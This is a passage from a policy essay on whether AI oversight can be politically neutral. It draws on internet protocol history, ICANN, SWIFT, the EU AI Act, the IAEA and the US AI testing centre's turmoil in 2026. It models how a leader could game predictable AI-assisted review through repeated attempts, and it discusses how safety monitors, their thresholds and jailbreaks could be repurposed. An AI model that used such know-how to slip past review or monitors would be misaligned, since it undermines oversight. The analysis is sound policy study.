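With invented figures of *q* = 0.1% and 20 attempts at each of 50 decision points, the chance is about 63%. If more standardised review makes the results easier to predict and raises *q* to 0.2%, the chance rises to about 86%. Limiting the leader to two attempts at each point would cut the chance to about 18%, even at the higher *q*.

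Peterson's main results use a simpler version. Let *x* be the share of decisions that go through AI-assisted review and *s* the degree of standardisation, both from 0 to 1. The leader's chance of success is 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + η*xs*. μ₀ is the danger that exists without the system, and η, which depends on the safeguards, measures how much the system adds. To keep the leader's chance of success below some level *p*, a country must keep μ below −ln(1 − *p*).

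This is the threshold in the model. For example, if people will tolerate a 50% chance of success, μ has to stay below about 0.69. With μ₀ = 0.1, η = 2 and *s* = 0.8, the country crosses the threshold when AI-assisted review covers about 37% of decisions. Peterson writes that the danger rises sharply beyond the threshold, but in this version the chance of success increases smoothly, and the threshold marks only the highest chance that people will tolerate.

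A government that expands AI review will also tend to standardise it, because it has too few people to examine the doubtful cases. If staff can examine 5% of all decisions and AI handles 20%, they can examine a quarter of the AI's cases. If AI handles 80%, they can examine only about 6%, so fixed rules have to settle almost all the rest.

### Why stricter procedure can add risk

Standardised review also makes open abuse harder, since clear rules and complete records expose a leader who breaks the law. Peterson assumes that this benefit starts large and then shrinks. The help that standardisation gives a leader who works within the rules does not shrink in the same way. The figures below are invented but follow the model's equations.

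| Degree of standardisation | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Chance that abuse within the rules succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 12% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 22% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 31% | 33% |
| 1 | 1% | 39% | 40% |

The first steps toward standardisation help a lot. Beyond a point somewhere near the middle, further standardisation does more harm than good, though even the most standardised system in this example is safer than one with no standards.

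Peterson offers no data, so we cannot tell where any real government falls in the table. The result also assumes that the government building the system acts in good faith and takes the danger into account, that the safeguards stay the same while AI review expands, and that open abuse and abuse within the rules succeed or fail independently. The most important assumption is that clearer rules do not shrink the contested group of actions very quickly. If they did, the leader would have less room to manoeuvre, and Peterson's appendix shows that the harmful effect could disappear. A lawyer who thinks that precise rules mostly close loopholes has good reason to doubt the table's last two rows.

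In Peterson's model, the added risk comes only from the predictability that helps insiders, not from the records that help courts and journalists, so Peterson does not conclude that governments should keep worse records. A government could keep complete logs while limiting how many drafts a minister's office may submit, giving the review to a body the minister does not control, and letting courts reverse decisions quickly. After a crisis, Peterson expects later governments to repair such a system only partly, because they have come to depend on it.

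This advice is hard to combine with Buterin's rules for credible neutrality, which call for mechanisms that are public, simple and stable. A simple, stable boundary is also easy to learn. Publishing the criteria may still help on balance, because it could narrow the gap Peterson worries about, where insiders understand the boundary far better than the outsiders who are supposed to check them. Limits on repeated testing would hinder a dishonest minister without hiding the rules from the public.

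### What survives a change of controller

These cases suggest that the same oversight methods can work with a fairly wide range of rules. The same label format worked for a church and an atheist society, and the same refusal tests can measure how well a model obeys a ban on bomb-making instructions or on criticism of a ruling party. Grok's praise of Hitler shows that applying a method to a new rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule precisely. Methods that are easier to adapt to new rules are also cheaper for a hostile government to repurpose.

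A neutral aim belongs to particular people at a particular time. Resnick and Miller did not design PICS to help dictators, and that would still be true if a dictator had used the same software for a different aim. A socialist who trusts the current makers of a monitor therefore still needs to know who could control it in ten years.

Neutrality of treatment depends on the current rules and on how people apply them, so a company can end it in an afternoon by adding opposition rallies to its list of forbidden categories. Designers can make such a change harder. Apple tried to do this by requiring two organisations to supply each hash, and Lessig by favouring a system that can block only one kind of material. Both approaches give up some content indifference to protect neutrality of treatment. Neither would stop Peterson's leader, who applies the existing rules to chosen enemies.

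Neutrality of effect is the hardest to defend. Anyone could use PICS, but a parent could filter one household with it and a government could filter a country. A tool that is open to everyone therefore gives the most power to those who already control a network, a company or a state. How much they gain depends on what they could have done without it. They gained little from PICS, because hardly anyone used it and censors did not need it. They probably gain more from AI monitors, because these can identify critics more precisely than keyword filters can.

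Making a list hard to change is not neutral in effect either. Suppose an oversight body can add or remove a forbidden category only if both main parties agree. A new government could not easily turn the monitor on its opponents, but it also could not drop the ban on advice about phone tracking, even if it had won an election by promising to. Requiring agreement only for additions would let either party shorten the list. That would protect dissidents better, but it would favour people who want less blocking.

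## What internet protocols and technical standards show

The internet's basic protocols are a better test than PICS of whether shared infrastructure can stay neutral. PICS never became important enough for anyone to fight over it for long, but the protocols did, and people on opposite sides of elections, lawsuits and wars now depend on them.

The Belfer Center explains that protocols are the rules and conventions for communication between networks. When somebody sends an email, their computer cuts it into packets and writes a destination address on each one. Routers pass the packets along using the address and don't need to read the contents. A technical standard is a published description that lets different companies build compatible equipment. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an organisation of engineers that anyone can join, writes most of the standards for internet protocols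 but can't make anybody use them.

People who call these protocols neutral usually mean that a router forwards a socialist's leaflet and a conservative's by the same rules. This is neutrality of treatment, and *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (ten Oever and Cath, 2017) uses the term "content agnosticism" for treating traffic identically regardless of its content. The protocols are also close to content-indifferent, since a network that carried email in the 1980s could later carry chatbot conversations under much the same forwarding rules. But the IETF claims less neutrality for itself than some of its admirers do, and states in its mission statement that "the Internet isn't value-neutral, and neither is the IETF".

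Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, argues that arrangements of technical architecture are also arrangements of power. One of her main cases, in *Protocol Politics* (2009), is the internet address. The engineers who designed the version still in wide use gave each address 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. That was plenty for a network of researchers, but once billions of people wanted to connect, addresses became scarce and somebody had to decide who got them. The engineers had not set out to ration addresses, and a longer address would have postponed or prevented the shortage. When others designed a replacement with far more addresses, they had to decide whether an address should reveal which device a person was using, which is a decision about privacy.

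### Designing for conflict

If engineers can't avoid affecting other people's conflicts, they might at least avoid settling them. Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues (2002) turned this idea into advice in *Tussle in Cyberspace*. They observed that the internet's creators had shared a goal, but its later users did not. Rights holders wanted to stop music fans from swapping recordings, governments wanted to listen to conversations that people wanted to keep private, and internet providers had to connect their networks to those of their fiercest competitors. They called these continuing conflicts "tussle".

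Clark and his colleagues give an example about prices. Some providers banned home customers from running a server unless they paid the higher business rate. A customer could get round the ban with a tunnel, which disguises one kind of traffic as another. Engineers who design a good tunnel shift power from the provider to the customer, and deciding not to design one leaves that power with the provider. Clark and his colleagues did not think charging businesses more was wrong, so they could not call either choice simply correct. They concluded that "there is no such thing as value-neutral design".

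They told engineers, "You are designing a playing field, not the outcome". A good design lets the result differ between places and change over time, because people will break or evade a rigid one. They also made two narrower recommendations.

- **Separate what people fight about from what they don't.** Domain names identify machines, but they also express trademarks, so disputes between companies over trademarks spread into the system for finding machines. Engineers should separate such functions even when they have no technical reason to, and even if the result is less efficient.
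- **Let each party choose.** Email users can pick their mail server, perhaps for its spam filter, and this puts pressure on providers to do better. Choice is a burden for inexperienced users, so Clark and his colleagues expected other organisations to rate services or sell software with the settings already chosen. (Parents who used PICS needed the same help and hardly got any.)

The advice about separation applies well to AI oversight. Suppose a company's monitor applies one threshold of 0.7 to every forbidden category. Protesters campaign successfully to raise it to 0.8, which lets through both the phone question, which scores 0.72, and a request for help with nerve gas that scores 0.75. If each category had its own threshold, the company could raise the one the protesters object to without weakening protection against nerve gas. The company could also keep the records engineers need to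 fix faults separate from those that identify users, so that a dispute about police access would not stop repairs. A socialist and a conservative could both support these changes, which cost little.

User choice is harder to carry over to AI oversight, because a lax monitor, unlike a bad spam filter, can harm people who didn't choose it. Users also have less power against AI companies than they had against internet providers. When providers gave each household a single address, customers connected a whole network of computers through it, and the providers had to respond. A chatbot's monitor runs on the company's computers, so a user who dislikes it can try a jailbreak or switch to a competitor but can't install anything to change it. A designer who wanted users to be able to challenge the company would have to give them a way to do it, such as a right of appeal.

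Like PICS, a design that allows different outcomes in different places favours whoever is strongest in each place, whether a censor or a court that protects demonstrators. Clark and his colleagues mainly wanted to keep the internet's architecture workable, and a flexible design probably does survive longer. But someone who cares most about dissidents could reasonably prefer a rigid design that protects them everywhere until a government breaks it.

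### The refusal to design for wiretapping

In 1999 the IETF had to decide whether to help one side of a conflict directly, after some of the engineers working on its standards for internet telephone calls asked whether to include wiretapping features. Telephone companies had long cooperated with the police, often because the law required it, and some telephone standards bodies had written interception into their standards. When the IETF called for a debate, it asked whether another organisation would do the work if the IETF refused. If so, it might be better for the IETF to do it, so that the taps would be as secure as possible and leave a reliable record.

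Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list on whether to add wiretapping features, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Some thought governments had no right to wiretap at all. Others thought wiretapping would happen anyway and that the people who had developed the technology should design the features. In a show of hands, few strongly supported adding the features and many opposed it, but a sizeable group abstained.

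The IETF (2000) announced in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when it wrote standards. It gave several reasons:

- Laws on wiretapping differ between countries, so an international body is the wrong place to design for them.
- Extra features make a protocol more complex, and complexity nearly always creates security holes.
- If a system allows secret listening, nobody can guarantee its users any privacy, so it is less secure even when no one is listening.
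- The police can often copy unencrypted traffic with ordinary tools for diagnosing faults, while a wiretap would reveal little about people who encrypt their messages properly.

The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because its members disagreed and it saw no way to detect the morality of an act "on the wire". A packet looks the same whether a detective or a blackmailer copies it. But the IETF did describe retargeting when it said that people tend to use an effective tool for whatever it can do, "no matter what its designers intended".

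The IETF refused every government alike, so its decision was neutral in treatment. Whether it was neutral in effect depends on the baseline, as in Raz's example of Uruguay. The police lost a power they were used to having if the baseline is the telephone network, but nothing if it is the internet as it already was. Accepting the features would have matched the telephone network but given the police a new power on the internet, so the IETF had no option that everyone would have recognised as staying out of the dispute.

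The consequences of the telephone industry's choice show that the security argument was sound. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated interception software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. But lawful taps have also helped to convict many criminals, and the IETF had declined to answer the political question of how to weigh that benefit against the security risk.

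The people who predicted that someone else would do the work were also right. The IETF's refusal changed who designed the taps and whose name was on them, but it did not prevent them. In 2004 the equipment maker Cisco published its own design for lawful interception. A note from the IETF's steering group referred readers to the 2000 policy, which explains why such designs come from individual companies and are not IETF standards. Publishing the design was consistent with that policy, in which the IETF asked companies to describe these mechanisms openly so that others could look for flaws.

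### Mass surveillance as an attack

The IETF went further after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed in 2013 how much internet traffic governments were collecting. In May 2014 it published *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), a statement of its members' consensus. *IETF Issues RFC 7258 Declaring That Pervasive Monitoring Is An Attack* (Robachevsky, 2014) connects the statement to the previous year's revelations about surveillance.

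Farrell and Tschofenig use "attack" in a technical sense, for behaviour that defeats the intentions of the people communicating, without their agreement and regardless of the attacker's motives. An intelligence agency, an advertising company and a criminal gang can all collect traffic with the same techniques, so a protocol can't block the gang without also blocking the agency. The IETF therefore committed to designing protocols that make mass surveillance much more expensive or, where possible, infeasible.

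The premise about techniques is correct, but the conclusion also needs a value judgment. Engineers who can't distinguish the agency from the gang could stop both or tolerate both, and someone who puts national security first might choose to tolerate both. The definition of "attack" already favours stopping them, because it treats the intentions of the people communicating as what should be protected. "Mass surveillance is an attack" is therefore arguably what Dung calls a mixed claim, even though the IETF called it a technical assessment.

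Farrell and Tschofenig also accept that some monitoring is useful, since spam filters have to read email and network managers have to watch traffic to keep it moving. They say that making networks unmanageable would not be acceptable, and expect engineers to find the right balance as cases arise. So even with a firm rule against surveillance, people still had to decide which kinds of monitoring counted as surveillance.

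These protections end when the message reaches the chatbot company. Encryption keeps the phone question secret in transit, but the company then decrypts it and runs its monitor. Under the 2000 policy's definition, someone who receives a private email and passes it on is not wiretapping, so a chatbot company could forward the question to the police without wiretapping anyone. An internet designed to resist surveillance therefore does little to limit AI oversight, which happens after the message arrives.

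### Whether the effects come from the protocol or its use

Some researchers wanted the internet's engineers to consider human rights in general, not just privacy. ten Oever and Cath wrote guidelines for this on behalf of a research group in the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's sister organisation. The guidelines are not a standard. The group read older protocol documents, observed meetings and interviewed more than 30 people from the IETF, then linked technical properties to rights. For example, it linked resistance to censorship with freedom of expression, and support for many languages with taking part in politics.

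ten Oever and Cath describe a disagreement about how far to take this. Ian Brown and colleagues think that engineers should build universal values into the internet's architecture, and that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the most legitimate list because elected governments around the world have accepted it. Clark and his colleagues, by ten Oever and Cath's account, object that these rights are not absolute, that people have other ways to defend them, and that engineers shouldn't make promises a protocol can't keep. The research group did not take a side. It asked engineers to make their decisions consciously and write down the reasons.

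Most of its advice is phrased as questions. One question in the updated version, *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* by Grover and ten Oever, is whether a protocol leaves any information readable that others could use to treat some traffic differently. A network operator can slow down video calls if packets show that they belong to one, but can't easily single out those calls if the protocol's designers encrypt that information.

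Brian Carpenter, who chaired one of the two IETF boards that issued the wiretapping policy, rejects much of this approach. In *A paper*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, Carpenter (2021) calls it ridiculous to suppose that a protocol could be designed so that using it necessarily promotes human rights. He argues that any security feature with a legitimate use also has criminal, military and repressive uses. He denies that protocols are political artefacts, and he doubts that the 2017 guidelines had much effect, since he could find only two draft standards from outside the research group that cited them. In the same discussion, another engineer, John Levine, complained that volunteers who reviewed drafts for human rights problems had mistaken a method for sending credentials, such as proof that a bank has a charter, for a compulsory way for governments to track citizens.

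Badiei and Fidler (2021), whose paper *The Would-Be Technocracy* Carpenter was reviewing, are also sceptical. They argue that predicting a protocol's political effects would take a "superhuman level of awareness" of one's own and other people's unconscious motives. Mueller and Badiei (2019) argue in *Requiem for a Dream* that human rights are mainly a political and institutional achievement and not a matter of technical design. On this view, protocol design cannot replace courts and elections in protecting privacy.

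The internet's history supports the sceptics, because the network developed in ways nobody could have worked out by reading its protocols. *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), describes how a network designed to have no centre acquired several. The protocols let packets take any available route, and in the 1990s many people concluded that no government could control the network. But about 300 undersea cables came to carry 97% of internet traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies came to hold much of the world's data. When a ship's anchor cut two cables off Egypt in 2008, much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down.

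Grover and ten Oever now concede that a protocol's impact can't be deduced from its design alone, but the design can still matter. An operator can discriminate against video calls only if it can identify them, and encryption makes that harder in every country at once. Carpenter himself grants that the early decision to send data in independent packets, rather than set up a connection for each call as telephone networks did, had significant commercial, social and political consequences. He also thinks that early decisions about domain names had consequences their designers could not have predicted. So his dispute with DeNardis is partly about whether unpredicted effects make something a "political artefact", much like the dispute over Pitt's knife.

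The same reasoning applies to a monitor. Auditors can't tell from its code alone whom it will burden, because that depends on who uses the chatbot and what happens after a flag. Yet a monitor that keeps no record of account names can't be used to give the police a list of protesters, whoever runs it. The sceptics' argument is a good reason to keep checking a system after its release, but it doesn't justify ignoring the system's design.

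### Domain names and bank messages

Both the internet and the banking system depend on a few central organisations, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put two of them under pressure in the same week.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names. When someone types an address ending in .ru, their computer relies on a central list, called the root, to find the servers that direct it to Russian sites. On February 28, 2022, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN for what he called sanctions on Russia's access to the internet. Fedorov (2022) wanted ICANN to revoke .ru and two other Russian domains, help cancel the certificates that let browsers connect securely to Russian sites, and shut down four servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg that hold copies of the root. According to TechRadar's *ICANN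 rejects call to remove Russian domains from the Internet*, he argued that Russian propaganda sites had helped make atrocities possible.

ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request. As Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off* reports, he wrote that ICANN acts to ensure that the internet's workings "are not politicised" and that it has "no sanction-levying authority". He also gave practical reasons, according to extracts from the letter on internetnews.me. Other companies issue the certificates and ICANN can't cancel them, while independent operators run the root servers. But ICANN does coordinate the list of domains, so in refusing to act on .ru it relied mostly on its rules and its view of its job.

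The banking network is the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT), which banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank now called Citibank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid choosing between New York and London. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

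SWIFT, too, tried to stay out of politics. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to its records. SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury ordered it to hand over data, an order that was hard to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and itself worried about Iran's nuclear programme, banned SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected them, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented". In March 2022 the EU ordered it to disconnect seven Russian banks, and SWIFT complied again.

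| | ICANN and Russia's domains | SWIFT and the banks |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the exclusion | Ukraine, which had no legal power over ICANN | The EU, whose law binds SWIFT |
| Whom it would affect | Everyone who used a Russian domain, including the opposition | Named banks and their customers |
| Who could carry it out | ICANN for the domains, and others for the certificates and servers | SWIFT |
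| Result | Refusal | Disconnection |

Law accounts for most of the difference between ICANN and SWIFT. ICANN turned down a request to remove .ru, while SWIFT obeyed a legal order, so the comparison doesn't show that ICANN is more willing to resist pressure or better designed. ICANN is a California corporation, and nobody has tested whether it would defy an American law requiring it to remove .ru.

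Farrell and Newman explain more generally that to use a network as a weapon, a government needs legal or physical control over a hub that others can't easily avoid, and institutions at home that let it use that control. It can then watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and the EU together could do both with SWIFT. The United States could also watch internet traffic, but it had committed to keeping online business largely free from government control and had few legal tools for cutting other countries off. It also thought that an open internet would spread democracy and help American companies.

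ICANN's distance from governments was partly the policy of one government, the United States. In the 1990s it threatened Jon Postel, one of the internet's pioneers, with criminal sanctions to stop him from moving management of the domain name system to a new global institution. It gave the job to ICANN instead, under a contract that kept an implicit American veto. Farrell and Newman say the veto was mainly meant to stop other states from taking control away from the private sector. The contract lapsed in 2016.

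The systems' design also mattered. SWIFT can disconnect one bank without disconnecting others, which makes it a convenient tool for sanctions. Removing .ru would have silenced propagandists, dissidents and hospitals alike, which made the request easier to refuse, and Russia could probably have kept many sites running for its own citizens. Spreading control among several organisations also helped, because Fedorov could not have achieved everything he wanted by writing to just one of them.

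Equal treatment did not protect SWIFT from political use. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and made it open its network to more institutions. This was fairer to the banks it had kept out, but as more banks joined, exclusion became a harsher punishment. *Weaponized Plumbing*, the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of Farrell and Newman's later book, notes that the people who built such networks often wanted to escape political control, but governments ended up using the networks anyway.

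SWIFT's legal home in one jurisdiction did not fully protect it from political pressure. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it threatened SWIFT with sanctions unless it disconnected Iranian banks again, which the EU opposed. SWIFT cut off important Iranian banks and said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. European politicians then began to discuss building a separate European payment network.

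An AI oversight system shared by many companies would resemble SWIFT more than ICANN. It could exclude one specific user or company, and a single operator could probably do this alone. Its designers could copy the division of control that limited ICANN's power, for example by having one organisation keep the list of forbidden categories and another, in a different country, keep the accounts. This would slow action against people whom nearly everyone wants to stop.

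### Standards under the EU AI Act

SWIFT became part of law enforcement against its founders' wishes, whereas the EU is deliberately giving standards bodies a legal role under the AI Act.

The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider has to reduce risks until those that remain are "acceptable", look for harmful biases in its data and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not give numbers for any of these. The European Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed standards. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, which makes it a "harmonised standard". Under Article 40, authorities then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them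 (a "presumption of conformity").

Companies don't have to follow the standard, but those that don't must show that their own method is just as good, while those that do have a presumption in their favour. Most companies will probably follow it because that is cheaper and safer, so a voluntary document can work much like a rule.

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, prepares the drafts. National standards bodies send delegations and vote on them. Many of the experts work for technology companies and consultancies, including American ones, because drafting takes years of meetings and these employers can pay for the time. Organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses can join the discussions but cannot vote.

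The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this arrangement in 2021, when the Act was still a draft. They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in the standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights and are hard for public interest groups to influence.

Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects 8% of qualified applicants from one group and 5% from another. A standard could cap the gap at two percentage points, in which case the standards committee has decided how much inequality the law will accept. Or it could require the company to measure and justify the gap, in which case the company decides first and a regulator may disagree later. The second version still determines who decides, even though it looks more neutral because it contains no number. It gives the first decision to the company, which has to pay for any correction.

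Defenders of the system point out that legislators can't write test methods for every product, and that the EU has used harmonised standards since the 1980s for goods such as toys and lifts. Public authorities also keep some power over the standards. The Commission can withhold the reference, and national governments and the European Parliament can object. If the standards don't deal adequately with fundamental rights, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications". The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since 2016, and in 2024 it ruled in favour of two organisations that wanted free public access to some of them.

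This is a good defence of standards for test methods and records, because a common way to measure false rejections helps everyone who argues about them, whatever gap they would accept. It is a weaker defence of standards that set limits. People of all parties agree that a toy should not choke a child, but they don't agree on what counts as fair hiring. *Tussle in Cyberspace* implies that measurement and limits should be separated, with engineers standardising the first and elected bodies setting the second. That would take legislators more time, and they chose words like "acceptable" partly because it is hard to agree on anything more precise.

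Delays have also made the committee's timetable a political matter. The committee missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, and a draft on quality management went out for public comment only that October. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, due to start in August 2026, until standards and other guidance were available. Under the proposal, the duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and by August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Because the committee was late, companies would get more time to prepare and job applicants would wait up to 16 months longer for protection.

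## Whether the bodies that run oversight can stay out of politics

However neutral a standard is, some organisation has to apply it, and that organisation has a boss, a budget and people who hope for a particular finding. Many proposals for AI oversight take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, as their model. Its inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and governments that disagree about much else rely on its measurements.

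### What counted as nuclear

In *Being Nuclear* (2012), the historian Gabrielle Hecht argues that what counts as nuclear has depended on negotiations among governments and companies as well as on physics, and has changed with the place and the decade. For example, a 1995 US government report on proliferation did not list Niger as having nuclear activities, although Niger had mined uranium for more than twenty years. But in 2003 the US government cited an alleged purchase of uranium from Niger as a sign that Iraq wanted a bomb.

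South Africa benefited both when the IAEA counted uranium production toward a seat on its governing board and when it left uranium mines out of its inspections. In the mid-1950s South Africa belonged to the small group of states that drafted the agency's statute. The statute gave a board seat to the most advanced nuclear country in each region, and it counted uranium production as part of being advanced. South Africa had no reactor yet, but it extracted uranium from the ore of its gold mines, so it took the seat for Africa and the Middle East. The agency then had to decide what to inspect. South Africa wanted to sell uranium with few conditions attached, and in Hecht's account it worked to keep mines and ore-processing plants off the list. The inspection rules of the 1960s left them off.

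There was a respectable technical case for leaving out the mines. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, so a state would need at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium and an enrichment plant, and an inspector with limited time will learn more at the plant. But the rule also spared countries that sold uranium and put the burden on those that bought it. India's delegates had already complained that inspections would fall on countries that needed foreign help and miss those with their own supplies. Hecht found that miners were worse off too, because officials who did not regard a uranium mine as a nuclear workplace often failed to measure the radioactive gas that miners were breathing.

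In 1977 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency gave South Africa's seat to Egypt. South Africa was still a major uranium producer, but other governments would no longer accept an apartheid state as the region's representative. By then South Africa was secretly working on nuclear weapons, and because it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could keep its enrichment plant closed to inspectors.

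An agency with this history still produced findings that powerful governments did not want. In 1992 its samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. After South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty, inspectors checked years of production records for missing material. In March 2003 the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents about Iraq and Niger were fakes and that inspectors had found no sign of a revived Iraqi weapons programme. The United States, which pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, invaded Iraq within two weeks. Two years later it tried and failed to block ElBaradei's reappointment.

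The agency's worst failure came from the narrow scope of its inspections. Before 1991 its inspectors checked only the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger protocol, which requires states that accept it to report on their uranium mines, among other things.

Politics therefore most influenced who sat on the board and what inspectors looked at. It had less influence on what they found, partly because another laboratory could repeat a measurement and no single government could dismiss the director.

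AI testers also have to settle their scope. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) describes an executive order of June 2, 2026, which directs three US agencies to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Wherever they draw the line, some companies will fall just below it. In February 2025, the British government renamed its testing body, the AI Safety Institute, the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its testers can measure hacking ability with complete fairness, but readers who worry most about discrimination or censorship will find nothing on those subjects in the institute's reports.

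### The US testing centre in 2026

The main AI testing body in the United States answers to one government. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". FedScoop noted, however, that the centre's main job appeared to be more or less the same.

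The centre got its third name from an order unrelated to its work. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The centre, housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not claim to be neutral between countries. Its official mission, as stated in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. An American socialist and an American conservative might both accept a national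 body of this kind if it treated them and the companies they favour alike, but events in 2026 gave them reasons to question whether it would.

In April the centre got a new director, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Burns started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to the *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The *Post*'s unnamed sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over military use of its models. The Commerce Department gave Mitchell a milder account, saying it chose somebody else while Burns was still going through onboarding.

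Burns's past work at Anthropic can be a good reason for caution, since the director would oversee tests of the company's models. But the department must have known about his time there when it offered him the job, and the usual remedy for such a conflict is to recuse the person from tests of that company's models. If the *Post*'s sources are right, the objection was at least partly to Anthropic's politics.

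Burns's successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and nobody gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that, according to reports, the White House had ousted Fall too, which goes further than the news coverage of the resignation did. The director of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting head.

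### The end of published reports

The centre also stopped publishing reports on the models it tested. White House officials told it to do so in June while they put the new executive order into effect, according to the *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The order set up a separate, classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and let the head of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

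The objections came from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the centre's published work on security flaws in Chinese models and asked the White House to let it publish "to the extent possible". Khanna complained that the centre had dropped the question of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told the centre to study that question.

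The centre was still publishing assessments of Chinese models in July. NIST (2026) released one of GLM-5.2 on July 17, and the centre and its British counterpart published a preliminary one of Kimi K3 the same month. By November, however, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone else do it. The centre could still publish which models it had tested, when, and whether they passed. Security also doesn't justify the disappearance of findings on how often a chatbot praises the Chinese government, since those wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack.

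### Whether closeness to the White House helps

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. Cairncross was one of the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing. The Associated Press's version in November, based on two former officials, was that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

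The argument for the move is that a testing office needs powerful people to listen to it. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions about AI, because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Others told the Associated Press that being closer could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The centre's regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute.

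The events of June support this argument. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market, then lifted the controls by the end of the month. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president. No official or company has to act on the centre's findings, so even scrupulously fair tests might make no difference.

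Britain's AI Security Institute is close to its government and appears to be doing well. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former official of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, as interim director. Like the US centre, it has no power to make companies cooperate. Yet when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the documents published with the models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US centre. According to Transformer, the institute has more than three times as many staff as the centre, which probably explains part of the difference.

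The British arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill. If a developer thinks the institute has become hostile, it can offer less access to its next model, and the institute can't do much about it. But a prime minister can't easily suppress findings that a developer has already published.

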